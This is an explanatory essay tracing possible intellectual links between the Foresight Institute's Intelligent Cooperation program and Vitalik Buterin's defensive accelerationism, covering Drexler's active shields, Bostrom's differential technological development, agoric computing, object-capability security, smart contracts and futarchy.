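# Foresight's Intelligent Cooperation program, defensive accelerationism and crypto-funded AI strategy

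## Foresight, Ethereum and the question of influence

The Foresight Institute is a California nonprofit that Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines molecule by molecule. In the early 2020s it began Intelligent Cooperation, a program of seminars, workshops and eventually a book on how people and artificial intelligences could deal with one another safely and voluntarily. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published an essay proposing defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which would speed up technologies that protect people and spread power. The two programs resemble each other, some of the same people have contributed to both, and cryptocurrency money pays for part of the work. This raises the question of whether Buterin took ideas from Foresight, directly or through others,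 or reached them independently.

### The Foresight Institute

Drexler expected nanotechnology to let people build machines at the scale of molecules, some of which would then build more machines. Both ideas were almost wholly theoretical in October 1989, when Foresight brought 150 invited participants to Palo Alto for the first conference on the subject. Foresight Institute's *1989*, a history of the event, lists technical talks on transistors and proteins as well as talks on the dangers. Ralph Merkle spoke on controlling self-replicating systems, and Arthur Kantrowitz argued for keeping the research open rather than classified.

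According to Foresight Institute's *1998*, Foresight was holding weekly meetings on computer security in Los Altos by late 1997, having concluded that nanotechnology and AI could not be safe in the long run without secure, reliable software. It is harder to say how much AI itself occupied the founders. The introduction to the anniversary film, Foresight Institute's *40 Years of Foresight*, includes machine intelligence among their subjects in 1986, but it was written in retrospect in the 2020s, and the 1989 conference was mostly about molecules. The later shift toward computing and AI is clearer. Foresight Institute's *What's Foresight?*, a podcast introduction, lists "computer science and crypto commerce for intelligent cooperation" as one of three focus areas, and in 2026 the institute runs a Secure AI program and funds work that uses AI to advance science and safety.

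Christine Peterson, Mark S. Miller and Allison Duettmann wrote the Intelligent Cooperation book. Peterson, who lectures on nanotechnology, AI and longevity, has been Foresight's executive director and its president, and by November 2026 she was running it again as interim president. According to Foresight Institute's *Mark S. Miller*, Miller is chief scientist of the software company Agoric, worked on the early hypertext system Xanadu, and was the main designer of E, a programming language with object-capability security, in which a program can use only the specific powers it has been given. Duettmann studied the philosophy of AI at the London School of Economics and joined Foresight in 2015. According to Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann*, she was president and CEO until October 2026 and now sits on the board. She also helped start the institute's AI safety grants, and an earlier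 Foresight profile lists her as an advisor to the Filecoin Foundation, which supports a blockchain network for storing data.

### Ethereum and Vitalik Buterin

A blockchain is a record that many computers store together, so that no single computer can rewrite it. If one of five housemates keeps the notebook of their shared expenses, the other four have to trust that person. If all five write down every new entry, and an entry counts only when most of the notebooks agree, a housemate who secretly edits one notebook gains nothing. Bitcoin uses a blockchain for payments. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, also lets people store and run programs on its blockchain.

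Those programs make smart contracts practical. A smart contract is an agreement written as a program that enforces its own terms. Suppose you buy a digital concert ticket from a stranger online. Whoever goes first risks getting nothing in return. With a smart contract, you send the money to the program and the seller sends it the ticket. The program swaps them once it holds both, and if one has not arrived by Friday, it returns the other. You and the seller no longer have to trust each other, but you both have to trust the code. The method also works best for things a computer can hold. *Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025), a chapter of the updated Foresight book, explains ordinary contracts with a farmer who takes her neighbor's fruit today and promises him a cow tomorrow, and a program could not deliver that cow.

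Roberts (2023) writes in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, a column for *Fortune*, that Buterin was 19 when he created Ethereum. When Buterin discussed d/acc on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, the host, Rob Wiblin, put Ethereum's market value at about $450 billion, 18 times its value in 2019. People who held its currency early could therefore fund research as well as write about it. In his 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", Buterin answered a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but asked for more caution about AI.

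### Many powers, and the balance of attack and defense

In a multipolar world, several actors, or several AIs, hold comparable power and none dominates. Duettmann's example is language, where nobody decides what English words mean. Speakers once had many loose words for warmth, and "heat" and "temperature" came to mean different things because people who needed the distinction began to draw it and others followed. She places markets in the middle of the range from multipolar to unipolar, since large companies have central management but no one manages the market. She places governments closer to the unipolar end. She prefers many powers because a single dominant actor can break the rule of consent without fearing any response.

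The offense-defense balance describes how easy a technology makes attacking compared with defending. A solid bicycle lock favors the owner because it is cheap and takes a thief with hand tools a long time to break. Cheap battery-powered angle grinders shift the balance toward the thief. Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) applies the same thinking to politics. He argues that decentralized and democratic arrangements do well where defense is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest.

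The concepts overlap here because a multipolar order lasts only while its members can defend themselves against the strongest among them. Buterin looks mainly to technology for that protection. Duettmann also looks to alliances, and her model is the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, which obliged France and Sweden to defend the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire against anyone who threatened it.

### Two similar proposals

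Intelligent Cooperation proposes that humans and AIs interact only by consent, so that each party expects to gain. It also proposes using better contracts and secure software to make these interactions safe on a large scale. Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) proposes speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack, as long as they do not give more power to a central authority.

Intelligent Cooperation and defensive accelerationism look alike because both try to avoid the same two dangers. Powerful technologies may spread until somebody uses them for mass destruction, and a government or company may gain permanent control by promising to prevent it. Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, the online summary of the updated book, warns against "statist solutions that centralize the capacity for violence" without checks, and hopes instead for decentralized defense in which many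 parties watch one another. Buterin likewise rejects both safety through central control and acceleration without regard to defense. Both also count on cryptography to let strangers cooperate without a trusted middleman.

Duettmann starts from consent, arguing that people tend to agree only to what they expect to benefit from, so voluntary dealings tend to help some without harming others. Buterin starts from the balance between attack and defense, which leads him to subjects that have little to do with contracts. His longest example in 2025 is an imagined 2042 pandemic that fades within two months because of filtered air, pocket virus detectors, and masks that people wear when a detector beeps.

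In October 2024, eleven months after Buterin's essay, Duettmann wrote that the book explores many themes of the "emerging d/acc community". She was comparing the two bodies of thought and did not claim that Buterin had read the book.

### Evidence of influence

An idea can have come from Foresight only if Foresight had it first and there was some way for it to reach the later author. The first condition is easy to meet, because the group was meeting and its book was out before November 2023. Useful evidence for the second includes a citation, an acknowledgement, attendance at the same event, a distinctive term or piece of code that reappears, and the author's own testimony. These differ greatly in strength, and each supports a claim of influence only to the extent that it would be less likely to exist if there had been no influence.

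A citation proves that an author knew of a work by the time of publication, but people also cite works they found late or disagree with. A cited idea also has to be traced to its original source. In 2025 Buterin placed d/acc in a classical liberal tradition and named, among others, John Stuart Mill and the writer Stewart Brand, with Brand's phrase "access to tools". Brand was an advisor to Foresight and appears in a photograph of one of its early conferences, but the phrase comes from the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which he launched in 1968, 18 years before Foresight existed. The citation is therefore evidence of Brand's influence on Buterin, but not of Foresight's.

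In the acknowledgements for Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann thanks Zooko Wilcox and Arthur Breitman, founders of the cryptocurrencies Zcash and Tezos, for giving seminars. This shows people from cryptocurrency helping to shape a Foresight book, which is the reverse of the influence in question. Duettmann does not thank Buterin. A shared acquaintance is even weaker evidence of influence. Juan Benet, who founded the company behind Filecoin, calls reading the book "essential" on the book's own page, and Buterin thanks Benet for feedback on the 2023 essay. So at least one person knew both texts. Benet may have carried an idea from the first to the second, but neither the blurb nor the thanks gives any sign of it.

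A distinctive term is easier to trace, because two people seldom invent the same odd phrase for the same thing. Foresight's own history has a good example. In the winter of 1997–98, Peterson chose "open source" to replace "free software", which newcomers kept taking to mean software that cost nothing. On February 5, 1998, her ally Todd Anderson, a Linux programmer, slipped the phrase into a remark on another subject at a meeting of free software advocates. Minutes later somebody else in the room used it, apparently without noticing. By the end of the month, the publisher O'Reilly & Associates and the browser company Netscape had adopted it. Words such as "decentralized" or "defense" can't be traced this way, since anyone might choose them. Copied code is the easiest to trace, because it usually arrives with its license notice, and version histories record who added it and when.

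The "open source" story rests on Peterson's recollection of her own achievement, and Foresight, which retells it, has an interest in the credit. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes the term, gives an outside account. It describes a group brainstorm that converged on the phrase, while Foresight describes a term deliberately planted, but both credit Peterson with the original suggestion.

Attendance at the same event proves only that two people could have talked. Many of the 150 guests in 1989 had come to hear about proteins or microscopes, and the guest list doesn't show what any of them learned. People also go to events because they already agree with the organizers, so shared views don't prove that an event influenced them. Shared venues are weak evidence for the same reasons. The Foresight Institute ran a weekly book club on *Gaming the Future* and advertised bounties on Gitcoin,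 a funding platform in the Ethereum world whose grant experiments Buterin had advised. The bounties show that the two communities could reach each other, but not that either influenced the other.

Resemblance between broad ideas is also weak evidence of influence. Two people who work with cryptography and distrust concentrated power will probably both recommend decentralized defense, whether or not either has read the other. Resemblance becomes hard to explain without copying only when it extends to something arbitrary, such as an unusual example, a peculiar order of steps or a shared mistake.

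Some evidence weighs against Foresight's influence. In his 2023 essay, Buterin traced the preference for protective technologies to the literature of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Effective altruists call the idea differential technology development, and Buterin pointed readers to a 2022 account of it by Oxford researchers. If that literature is enough to explain the idea, its similarity to Foresight's thinking is much weaker evidence of influence. Foresight may still have had some influence, because Buterin could have met the idea in both places, and the literature may itself have drawn on Foresight.

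### Inheritance and convergence

*Direct inheritance* means that someone took an idea from a Foresight source and that a citation, acknowledgement, reused code or testimony shows it. Eric Raymond, the free software advocate who promoted "open source" to the press, is a clear case. He endorsed the phrase at the meeting of February 5 and later amended his published account to credit Peterson.

*Indirect inheritance* means that an idea began at Foresight, or passed through it, and reached its user through someone else's work. Buterin, for example, writes of "open-source" vaccines and medical imaging tools. He got the term from the software world, which had used it for years, and would have used it even if he had never heard of Peterson. An inheritance can also be small. In this case Foresight contributed only the name, since programmers were sharing source code long before 1998.

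*Convergence* means that people reached similar ideas separately, from different sources or experiences. In 2025, Buterin argued against central control using examples from Covid: governments had funded risky virus research that may have started the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. At the Foresight group's opening session, summarized in Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*, Peterson worried about surveillance cheap enough to stop freedom movements before they grew, and Miller about software that is "insecurable". These examples suggest that they reached similar conclusions from different concerns.

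Influence is harder to classify when Foresight and Ethereum share a source. Researchr's conference profile *Mark Miller* calls Miller "an early cypherpunk", one of the activists who from the early 1990s promoted cryptography to protect privacy and freedom. *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again* (Buterin, 2023) claims the same tradition for Ethereum. If Foresight and Ethereum each took an idea from the cypherpunks, the similarity is convergence, because Foresight did not pass the idea on. If Miller was the cypherpunk who supplied it, the similarity is indirect inheritance. Only the dates and documents for that particular idea can settle which it is. Convergence is always the hardest of the three to prove, because ideas can also pass through unrecorded conversations.

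## 1986–2022: Defense before offense, from nanotechnology to a general principle

Buterin took the preference for protective technologies from effective altruist literature, but much of the reasoning behind it comes from nanotechnology. Drexler argued in 1986, the year he co-founded Foresight, that the world would need defenses against tiny machines that copy themselves. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to dangerous technologies in general and named the principle differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that defenses arrive first. Researchers at Oxford developed the principle further in 2022, and Buterin pointed his readers to their paper a year later.

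### Drexler's active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. A malicious or badly designed assembler might copy itself until it had consumed much of the living world. Drexler concluded that no one must release even one dangerous replicator before the world was prepared.

Preparation is hard because the weapon is simpler than the defense. A dangerous replicator only has to feed and multiply, while a defense has to cope with every replicator that an intelligent enemy might design. Drexler compared them to a bacterium and an immune system. He also expected the defense to consist of machines that only assemblers could build, so nobody could finish it until dangerous replicators were already possible. Design-ahead, or planning a machine before the tools to build it exist, would shorten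 the delay, but Drexler did not think it would remove it entirely, and he foresaw "a time of danger". Defenses had to be ready before dangerous replicators escaped or reached hostile hands, which meant gaining time to build them.

Drexler proposed several ways for the "leading force", whoever built assemblers first, to gain time. Ordinary people could have limited assemblers, which would make houses or toothbrushes but could not copy themselves indefinitely or accept new instructions. Inventors could work in sealed assembler labs, thumb-sized devices with a workspace no wider than a human hair. Anyone who broke into one would set off a charge that destroyed everything inside. Drexler reasoned that if these tools were widely used, other groups would have less reason to develop assemblers themselves. The leading force could also destroy its records of how it had made the first ones. He thought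 these measures would only delay other groups, since the desire for power would eventually drive somebody else to succeed.

The delay was for building active shields, which are automated defenses that find and fight threats as white blood cells do. Drexler wanted engineers and hobbyists to develop them inside the sealed labs by pitting attacking machines against defending ones until the defense reliably won. He thought defense could win because living things have held off viruses and bacteria for a billion years, and because defenders fight on home ground with stockpiles and allies. AI would also help. If automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, a one-year lead would equal a million years of human design work.

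Later in the book, Drexler widened the term to cover any automated or semiautomated system "designed to protect without threatening". His example is a defense in space that fires only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side launched them. Its builders could not use it to attack anyone or to blockade space. This comes close to Buterin's condition that defensive technology should not give more power to a central authority.

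The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) gives a reason to doubt that shields are so harmless. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, he recalls that many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield would make the United States less vulnerable to retaliation, and so more willing to strike first. Drexler's version avoids this problem only if it protects both sides and both sides believe it does. Drexler therefore suggested letting other nations inspect its key designs and components.

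He rejected the simpler option of stopping the research. Replicators are microscopic and AI software is intangible, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than the rare isotopes and large reactors of nuclear programs. Biochemistry also leads to nanotechnology in small, useful steps, with no natural place to stop. A country that gave up the research alone would hand the lead to a more repressive one, and Drexler called worldwide policing by anything like a modern government "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease". He still wanted activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" of particular threats, so the book already contained both parts of the later principle, speeding up defenses and delaying weapons.

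Drexler thought a stable balance of power was too much to hope for, because a country that fell a single day behind might be lost. He wanted the democracies to keep their lead, under strong checks and balances. He expected that if a leading force doubted it could win an arms race, it would stop its rivals from catching up. Foresight's book later applied his term "active shields" to the opposite arrangement, in a chapter titled *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* and subtitled "Multipolar Active Shields".

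*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) credits Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators, although Merkle was a Foresight speaker and not an independent judge. The danger from such replicators now looks less central because, according to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, Drexler and others later found that microscopic replicating assemblers were far from the most efficient way to manufacture with atomic precision. The argument about simple weapons and complicated defenses does not depend on these assemblers.

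### Bostrom's principle

In April 2001 Bostrom, then at Yale, presented a paper on human extinction at Foresight's Senior Associates Gathering in Palo Alto. On May 12 he emailed a link to what he called a presentable version, *Existential Risks* (2001), and said he would give the paper again in Berlin. The paper appeared in a journal in March 2002. There, Bostrom (2002) thanked the Foresight audience for its comments and defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

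Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction. Like Drexler, he thought a destructive replicator would be easier to develop than a defense against it, and he inferred a "period of vulnerability" between the two. He cited *Engines of Creation* for the term "active shield" and for the difficulty of regulating machines that need no rare materials. The term was already being used more loosely. In an August 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Active Shield Concepts*, Bradbury (1999) explained it from memory as something like a car's airbag, or a fabric that stiffens when something sharp presses on it. Bostrom used it in Drexler's sense, for a worldwide immune system, which suggests he took it from the book. By the standards set out earlier, this is direct inheritance from a founder of Foresight.

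Bostrom generalized the argument. In section 9.4 he reasoned that somebody will probably develop a very profitable technology even if it is illegal. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-spreading replicators could end humanity. However, people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

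In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, people rely on much the same tools, though anyone planning for an epidemic might draw up a similar list.

Foresight gave Bostrom an audience, but that did not make it the source of the principle. It is unclear whether the audience in Palo Alto heard about differential development, because the abstract in his May email mentions implications for policy and ethics but not the order in which technologies are developed.

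Foresight's meetings also included views that it never adopted. In a paper for a Foresight conference, now in the institute's archive, Mark Gubrud concluded that nanotechnology would ultimately require an "integrated international security system". Bostrom cited the paper, thanked Gubrud, and used the same phrase for the system he recommended. He almost certainly got the phrase from Gubrud, and it describes something much more centralized than the program Foresight later built.

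### The window between weapon and shield

Invented numbers can illustrate Bostrom's reasoning. Suppose a dangerous replicator becomes possible in year 10 and a working shield in year 16, leaving a six-year window. Suppose also that five groups can build the replicator during that window, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of releasing it. Five groups over six years make 30 group-years, and the world avoids disaster only if there is no release in any of them. The chance of that is 0.99^30, or about 74 percent, so the chance of disaster is about 26 percent. For *n* groups, a yearly release chance *p* for each and a window of *W* years, the chance of disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nW*).

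| What changes | Replicator possible | Shield ready | Groups | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 16 | 5 | 26% |
| Shield comes three years sooner | Year 10 | Year 13 | 5 | 14% |
| Shield comes three years sooner, replicator one year later | Year 11 | Year 13 | 5 | 10% |
| Both come two years sooner | Year 8 | Year 14 | 5 | 26% |
| A leaky ban stops two of the groups | Year 10 | Year 16 | 3 | 17% |

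Speeding up both technologies equally does not change the danger, so Bostrom called a development neutral if it helped offense and defense equally. He made an exception for developments by responsible countries, which would increase "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". The leaky ban also helps, which supports one of Nielsen's criticisms, that Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. Nielsen compared bans to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar.

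In this example the danger disappears only if the shield is ready by year 10. Drexler thought this was impossible for nanotechnology because the shield needs the same assemblers as the weapon. The principle applies better to disease, because people can filter the air and stockpile masks before anyone has designed the virus.

The arithmetic also depends on everyone being able to tell defensive technology from offensive technology. Nielsen's hardest cases are those where this is difficult. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens terrible destruction, but it is meant to prevent the first strike. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. Nielsen did not dismiss the idea, but he wanted people with different views to keep reassessing what counts as defensive, especially since funders had begun to spend money on it.

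### Preemption, surveillance and superintelligence

Bostrom's paper also contains proposals that would look out of place in d/acc. In section 9.3 he imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, that plans for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, and that other laboratories were close behind. He hoped most countries would accept temporary limits and monitoring. If a country refused after all attempts at persuasion, he thought a powerful nation or coalition should force it to comply, with a preemptive strike if necessary. He argued that the mere decision to go ahead without regulation would be an act of aggression, more dangerous to the world than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He also thought the attackers should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to the country's people.

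This takes the previous example's reasoning to its limit, concluding that somebody must keep the weapon from spreading if the defense cannot be developed sooner. That requires a strong power to judge the danger correctly and then give up the advantage. Buterin doubts that such a power can be relied on. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained quotes him as objecting that enthusiasm for military technology requires believing that the dominant power "will reliably be one of the good guys in most conflicts". He was criticizing accelerationists, not Bostrom, but the objection applies equally well to section 9.3.

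Bostrom also listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing "as vigorously as possible", because it would make necessary rules easier to enforce. He acknowledged in a note that dictators could abuse it, and he favored the writer David Brin's idea of two-way transparency, in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin feared that once AI could interpret everything surveillance collects, "there may be no place to hide", and a totalitarian government might stay in power forever.

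On this point d/acc is closer to Drexler, who warned about worldwide policing, than to Bostrom, who made a case for surveillance. Buterin's caution therefore cannot have come from Bostrom, but it need not have come from Drexler either, since the cypherpunk tradition he claims for Ethereum explains it well enough.

They also disagree about AI. Bostrom wanted superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that superintelligence could speed up work on the shield. If it made all research ten times faster in the example above, the replicator would become possible in year 1 and the shield would be ready about seven months later. Nielsen objected that AI might help offense more. If it made weapons research ten times faster but shield research only twice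 as fast, the replicator would come in year 1 and the shield in year 8, and the window would grow from six years to seven. Buterin applies Bostrom's principle but rejects his conclusion about superintelligence, which Buterin treats as the technology that calls for the most caution.

### The Oxford paper of 2022

In October 2022, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) turned the principle into advice for governments, companies and philanthropists. Sandbrink and Hobbs wrote it with Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg, and most of the five worked at Oxford. The paper started from climate change, where clean energy had shown that the timing of one technology can limit the harm done by another, and went on to synthetic biology and AI.

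They recommended advancing three kinds of technology, which Sandberg explained with examples in a later chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies change the dangerous thing itself, as when engineers fit nuclear weapons with electronic locks. Defensive technologies reduce the damage without changing it, as seat belts do. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

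Sandberg also looked at when bans work. Most countries banned human cloning, and the bans seem to have worked because few people wanted it. The United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because software is easy to copy and global trade on the internet was growing. No ban in his survey was completely effective, much as Bostrom had predicted. Sandberg added an argument that suits private donors. When many people can each pay for a protection, one person's good judgment is enough to get it built, just as one person's bad judgment is enough to cause harm when many people can each release something dangerous.

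It is often hard to judge whether research has military value. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw none in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

The paper's link to Foresight is easy to miss because the Oxford researchers, announcing their preprint on a forum for effective altruists, credited differential technology development to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sandberg's chapter gives the same origin. Nielsen traced the term to Bostrom's 2002 paper, in which he acknowledged his debts to Drexler and thanked Foresight. Drexler's warning about replicators therefore reached Buterin indirectly, through Bostrom and then the Oxford paper, though by then the summary no longer mentioned nanotechnology. The case for Foresight's own influence is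 weaker, since its recorded role was limited to publishing some of Bostrom's sources and hosting an early version of his talk.

Drexler or Sandberg might have supplied a shorter route. The Oxford researchers wrote the paper at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. Drexler was a senior research fellow there, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*. The researchers thanked people at the institute's work-in-progress meetings without naming him, so he may have commented on the paper or never seen it. Sandberg spoke to Foresight's Intelligent Cooperation group, but neither the announcement nor his chapter credits Foresight.

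The idea is also simple enough that people could have reached it without any of them. Sandberg found a forerunner in China's Warring States period, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught besieged cities how to defend themselves, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

The Oxford researchers subtitled the first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) "a responsible innovation principle", and later changed "principle" to the milder "consideration". When Sandbrink et al. (2024) published the peer-reviewed version, they renamed it *Risk-sensitive innovation*. About five months later, in *d/acc*, Buterin still used the older word, urging people to "differentially focus" on technologies that improve defense.

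## 1988–2026: Contracts in software, from market-based computing to Ethereum wallets

Two years after *Engines of Creation*, Drexler and Mark S. Miller proposed letting programs that do not trust one another share computers by trading. Miller spent the following decades on the security that such trading needs, and MetaMask, a widely used wallet for holding and spending Ethereum's currency, now runs software that came out of his work. This connection between Foresight's circle and Ethereum is better documented than the one through Bostrom, but it is mainly to MetaMask's engineers and only weakly to Buterin.

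### Programs that trade

In 1988 Miller and Drexler published three papers on what they called agoric computing, after the Greek word for a marketplace. The main one, *Markets and Computation*, compared the usual way of running a computer to central planning. An operating system divides memory and processor time by fixed rules, but the knowledge of which jobs matter most is spread among thousands of programmers. Miller and Drexler repeatedly quoted the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had made a similar objection to planned economies.

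Their alternative gave every piece of hardware an owner, who charged programs for using it. A program that draws weather maps, for example, would pay for storage and processor time, buy a forecast from another program, and bill the person who wanted the map for all of this plus a royalty for the program's author. If storage became scarce, its price would rise, and programs that could manage with less would save money by giving some up, so nobody would have to decide centrally which program gave way.

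Trade depends on property, so Miller and Drexler required that no program be able to read or alter another's contents, and that programs exchange information and access only by mutual consent. They remarked that programmers had "reinvented the notion of property rights" while trying to keep the parts of large systems from corrupting one another's data. Foresight's book, which Miller co-wrote, applies the same rule of consent to people and AIs. In 1988 Miller and Drexler justified the rule on purely practical grounds, because they saw no moral reason to protect the freedom of simple programs.

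They also noticed that a computer system can make a rule impossible to break, whereas a law can only punish people who break it, so they thought some arrangements that fail in society might work in software. Smart contracts would later depend on this advantage.

They predicted that small programs would group together into something like firms rather than negotiate over everything, because the bookkeeping for a very small transaction uses more resources than it saves. The economist Ronald Coase had given the same reason for the existence of human firms. They also included a section explaining why, if the idea was good, nobody had already built such a system.

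Operating systems still mostly ration memory by fixed rules. Ethereum comes closer to the 1988 proposal, because people pay a fee for every step of computation their programs carry out on it. Ethereum seems to have arrived at this design independently, though, since Buterin's stated reason for the fee was to stop attackers from tying up the whole network with programs that never finished.

### Object-capability security

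Most computers decide what a program may do by checking who is running it. A card game that you start can usually read your letters, because you can read them. Object-capability security replaces the question of who is asking with the question of what the program holds. The idea is older than Foresight, and Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) traces it to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. It works like this:

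1. A new program starts with no powers. It cannot open files, reach the internet or spend money.
2. It gains a power only when another program hands it a reference to an object that exercises that power. The reference works like a key that nobody can forge, so the object does not need to check who holds it.
3. The holder can pass the reference on to other programs. A program without the reference cannot use the object.
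4. Before passing it on, the holder can wrap the object in a weaker one, such as an object that reads a file but cannot change it. Programmers call this attenuation.
5. The wrapper can include an off switch, so that whoever lent the power can take it back.

A hacked program can then do only as much damage as its own references allow. The method does not make programs correct or stop people from giving the wrong program access.

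Miller's language E follows these rules. Miller, Morningstar and Frantz (2000) used it to write financial contracts, including a covered call option. Suppose Alice owns 100 shares and sells Bob the right to buy them at $50 each until June. The option is "covered" if she sets the shares aside at the start so that she cannot sell them to somebody else. Normally Bob relies on a broker or a court to enforce this. In E, a program holds the shares and releases them to Bob if he pays, or returns them to Alice in June if he does not.

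The programmer writes only code that passes references from one object to another. E automatically turns this into a cryptographic protocol, which in the example coordinates five parties who distrust one another. Miller and his colleagues wanted to spare people from designing new cryptography for every contract. They also wrote a simple form of electronic money in 25 lines of E. According to Agent Communications Vault's *Capability-based Financial Instruments*, they were joining three fields that had worked separately: object-oriented programming, secure operating systems and financial cryptography.

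### Szabo's contracts and Hanson's markets

The computer scientist Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract". His best-known explanation appeared in 1996 in *Extropy*, a magazine for technological optimists. Early Days of Ethereum, a history site, highlights his comparison with a vending machine, which takes coins and delivers a drink without a clerk. Szabo also imagined a car that would stop working if the borrower fell behind on the loan, though he thought it would be rude to switch it off on the freeway.

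The economist Robin Hanson worked on a different use of contracts, finding out what people know. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a token that pays $1 if some event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the event's chance at about 30 percent. In *Futarchy*, Hanson (2000) proposed a form of government in which citizens would vote on how to measure national welfare and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it.

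Both men had published these ideas long before Foresight started Intelligent Cooperation. Hanson later gave a seminar to the group.

### Whom the founders of Ethereum cited

In the *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014), Buterin credited Szabo with a 2005 plan for a land registry that many computers would maintain together. Buterin explained that Szabo could not build it because nobody yet had a suitable way to keep the computers' copies in agreement. Buterin also mentioned futarchy as a possible way to govern online organizations, without naming Hanson in the text. Miller, Drexler and Hanson do not appear among the 21 entries in his list of further reading.

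Gavin Wood, another co-founder of Ethereum, credited early work on smart contracts to Szabo and Miller in *Ethereum*, the technical specification he wrote before the network's launch. He cited "The Future of Law", a talk Miller gave in August 1997 at the Extro 3 conference. So at least one founder knew of Miller as a forerunner, but this doesn't show that Ethereum borrowed from him. Wood added that the early work had proposed no specific system, and he traced the core of Ethereum to Buterin's proposal of November 2013. Some of the currency's units are also named after pioneers of digital money and contracts. The smallest is the wei, after Wei Dai, and larger ones are the szabo and the finney, after Szabo and Hal Finney.

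Hanson's influence on Buterin is much clearer. Hanson told CoinDesk (2016) that Buterin had contacted him in 2014 with questions about futarchy. In *An Introduction to Futarchy*, published that August, Buterin (2014) credited Hanson with the idea and used a proposed bank bailout to explain it. In his example, voters have chosen GDP in ten years as their measure of success. One token pays $1 for each trillion dollars of GDP if the bailout goes ahead, and another pays the same if it does not. If the first trades at $24.94 and the second at $26.20, traders expect a larger economy without the bailout, so the government lets the banks fail. The market then cancels every trade in the first token.

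An obvious objection is that a rich bank could buy the first token until its price was higher. Buterin answered by referring readers to a video of Hanson debating the political writer Curtis Yarvin, who used the name Mencius Moldbug. Hanson and the economist David Friedman, who joined in, argued that a distorted price would attract better-informed traders, who could profit by correcting it.

Buterin concluded that futarchy suited large decisions better than small ones, because traders have little reason to bet on small effects. Suppose an analyst expects a company's shares to reach $7.20, give or take $2.50, and thinks its chief executive adds 8 cents to the price. Even if she is right about the 8 cents, an ordinary swing in the share price can wipe out her winnings. Buterin also thought futarchy suited organizations that run on a blockchain, which could use it just to allocate a budget.

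The video almost certainly shows a debate at Foresight's conference of January 2010. *Foresight 2010* (Peter, 2010), a blog post by a stock market speculator who attended, describes Hanson and Moldbug debating futarchy there. Buterin was therefore recommending a recording of a Foresight event in 2014, the clearest trace of the institute in his early writing. Foresight's part was still small. It hosted one argument about manipulation, but Hanson had published futarchy ten years before the conference, and Buterin could ask him about it directly. Buterin has kept his interest in prediction markets, which reappear in his 2023 essay on d/acc.

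Buterin has also reached other people's ideas independently more than once. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Vitalik Buterin on Cryptoeconomics and Markets in Everything* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen pointed to two well-known results, associated with Greg Mankiw and Fischer Black, that Buterin seemed to have rediscovered without knowing the papers. Buterin replied that he learned economics from papers, conferences and what economists wrote online. Sharing a general economic idea with Miller or Drexler is therefore poor evidence that he took it from them.

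### One payment or the whole wallet

Ethereum's tokens show what object-capability security adds. Suppose Ana has 1,000 tokens and wants to buy a 50-token concert ticket through an app. Many apps ask for unlimited approval so that customers do not have to approve each purchase. If Ana agrees, the program that keeps the token balances will let the app move any number of these tokens out of her wallet until she cancels the approval.

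With a capability, Ana's wallet would instead create a small object that pays out 50 tokens once and then stops working. The wallet would give the app a reference to that object and nothing else. If attackers took over the app, the most that Ana could lose would be:

| When attackers take over the app | Unlimited approval | Power to spend 50 tokens once |
|---|---|---|
| Before she buys the ticket | 1,000 tokens | 50 tokens |
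| After she buys the ticket | 950 tokens | Nothing |
| After she buys the ticket and adds 500 tokens to the wallet | 1,450 tokens | Nothing |

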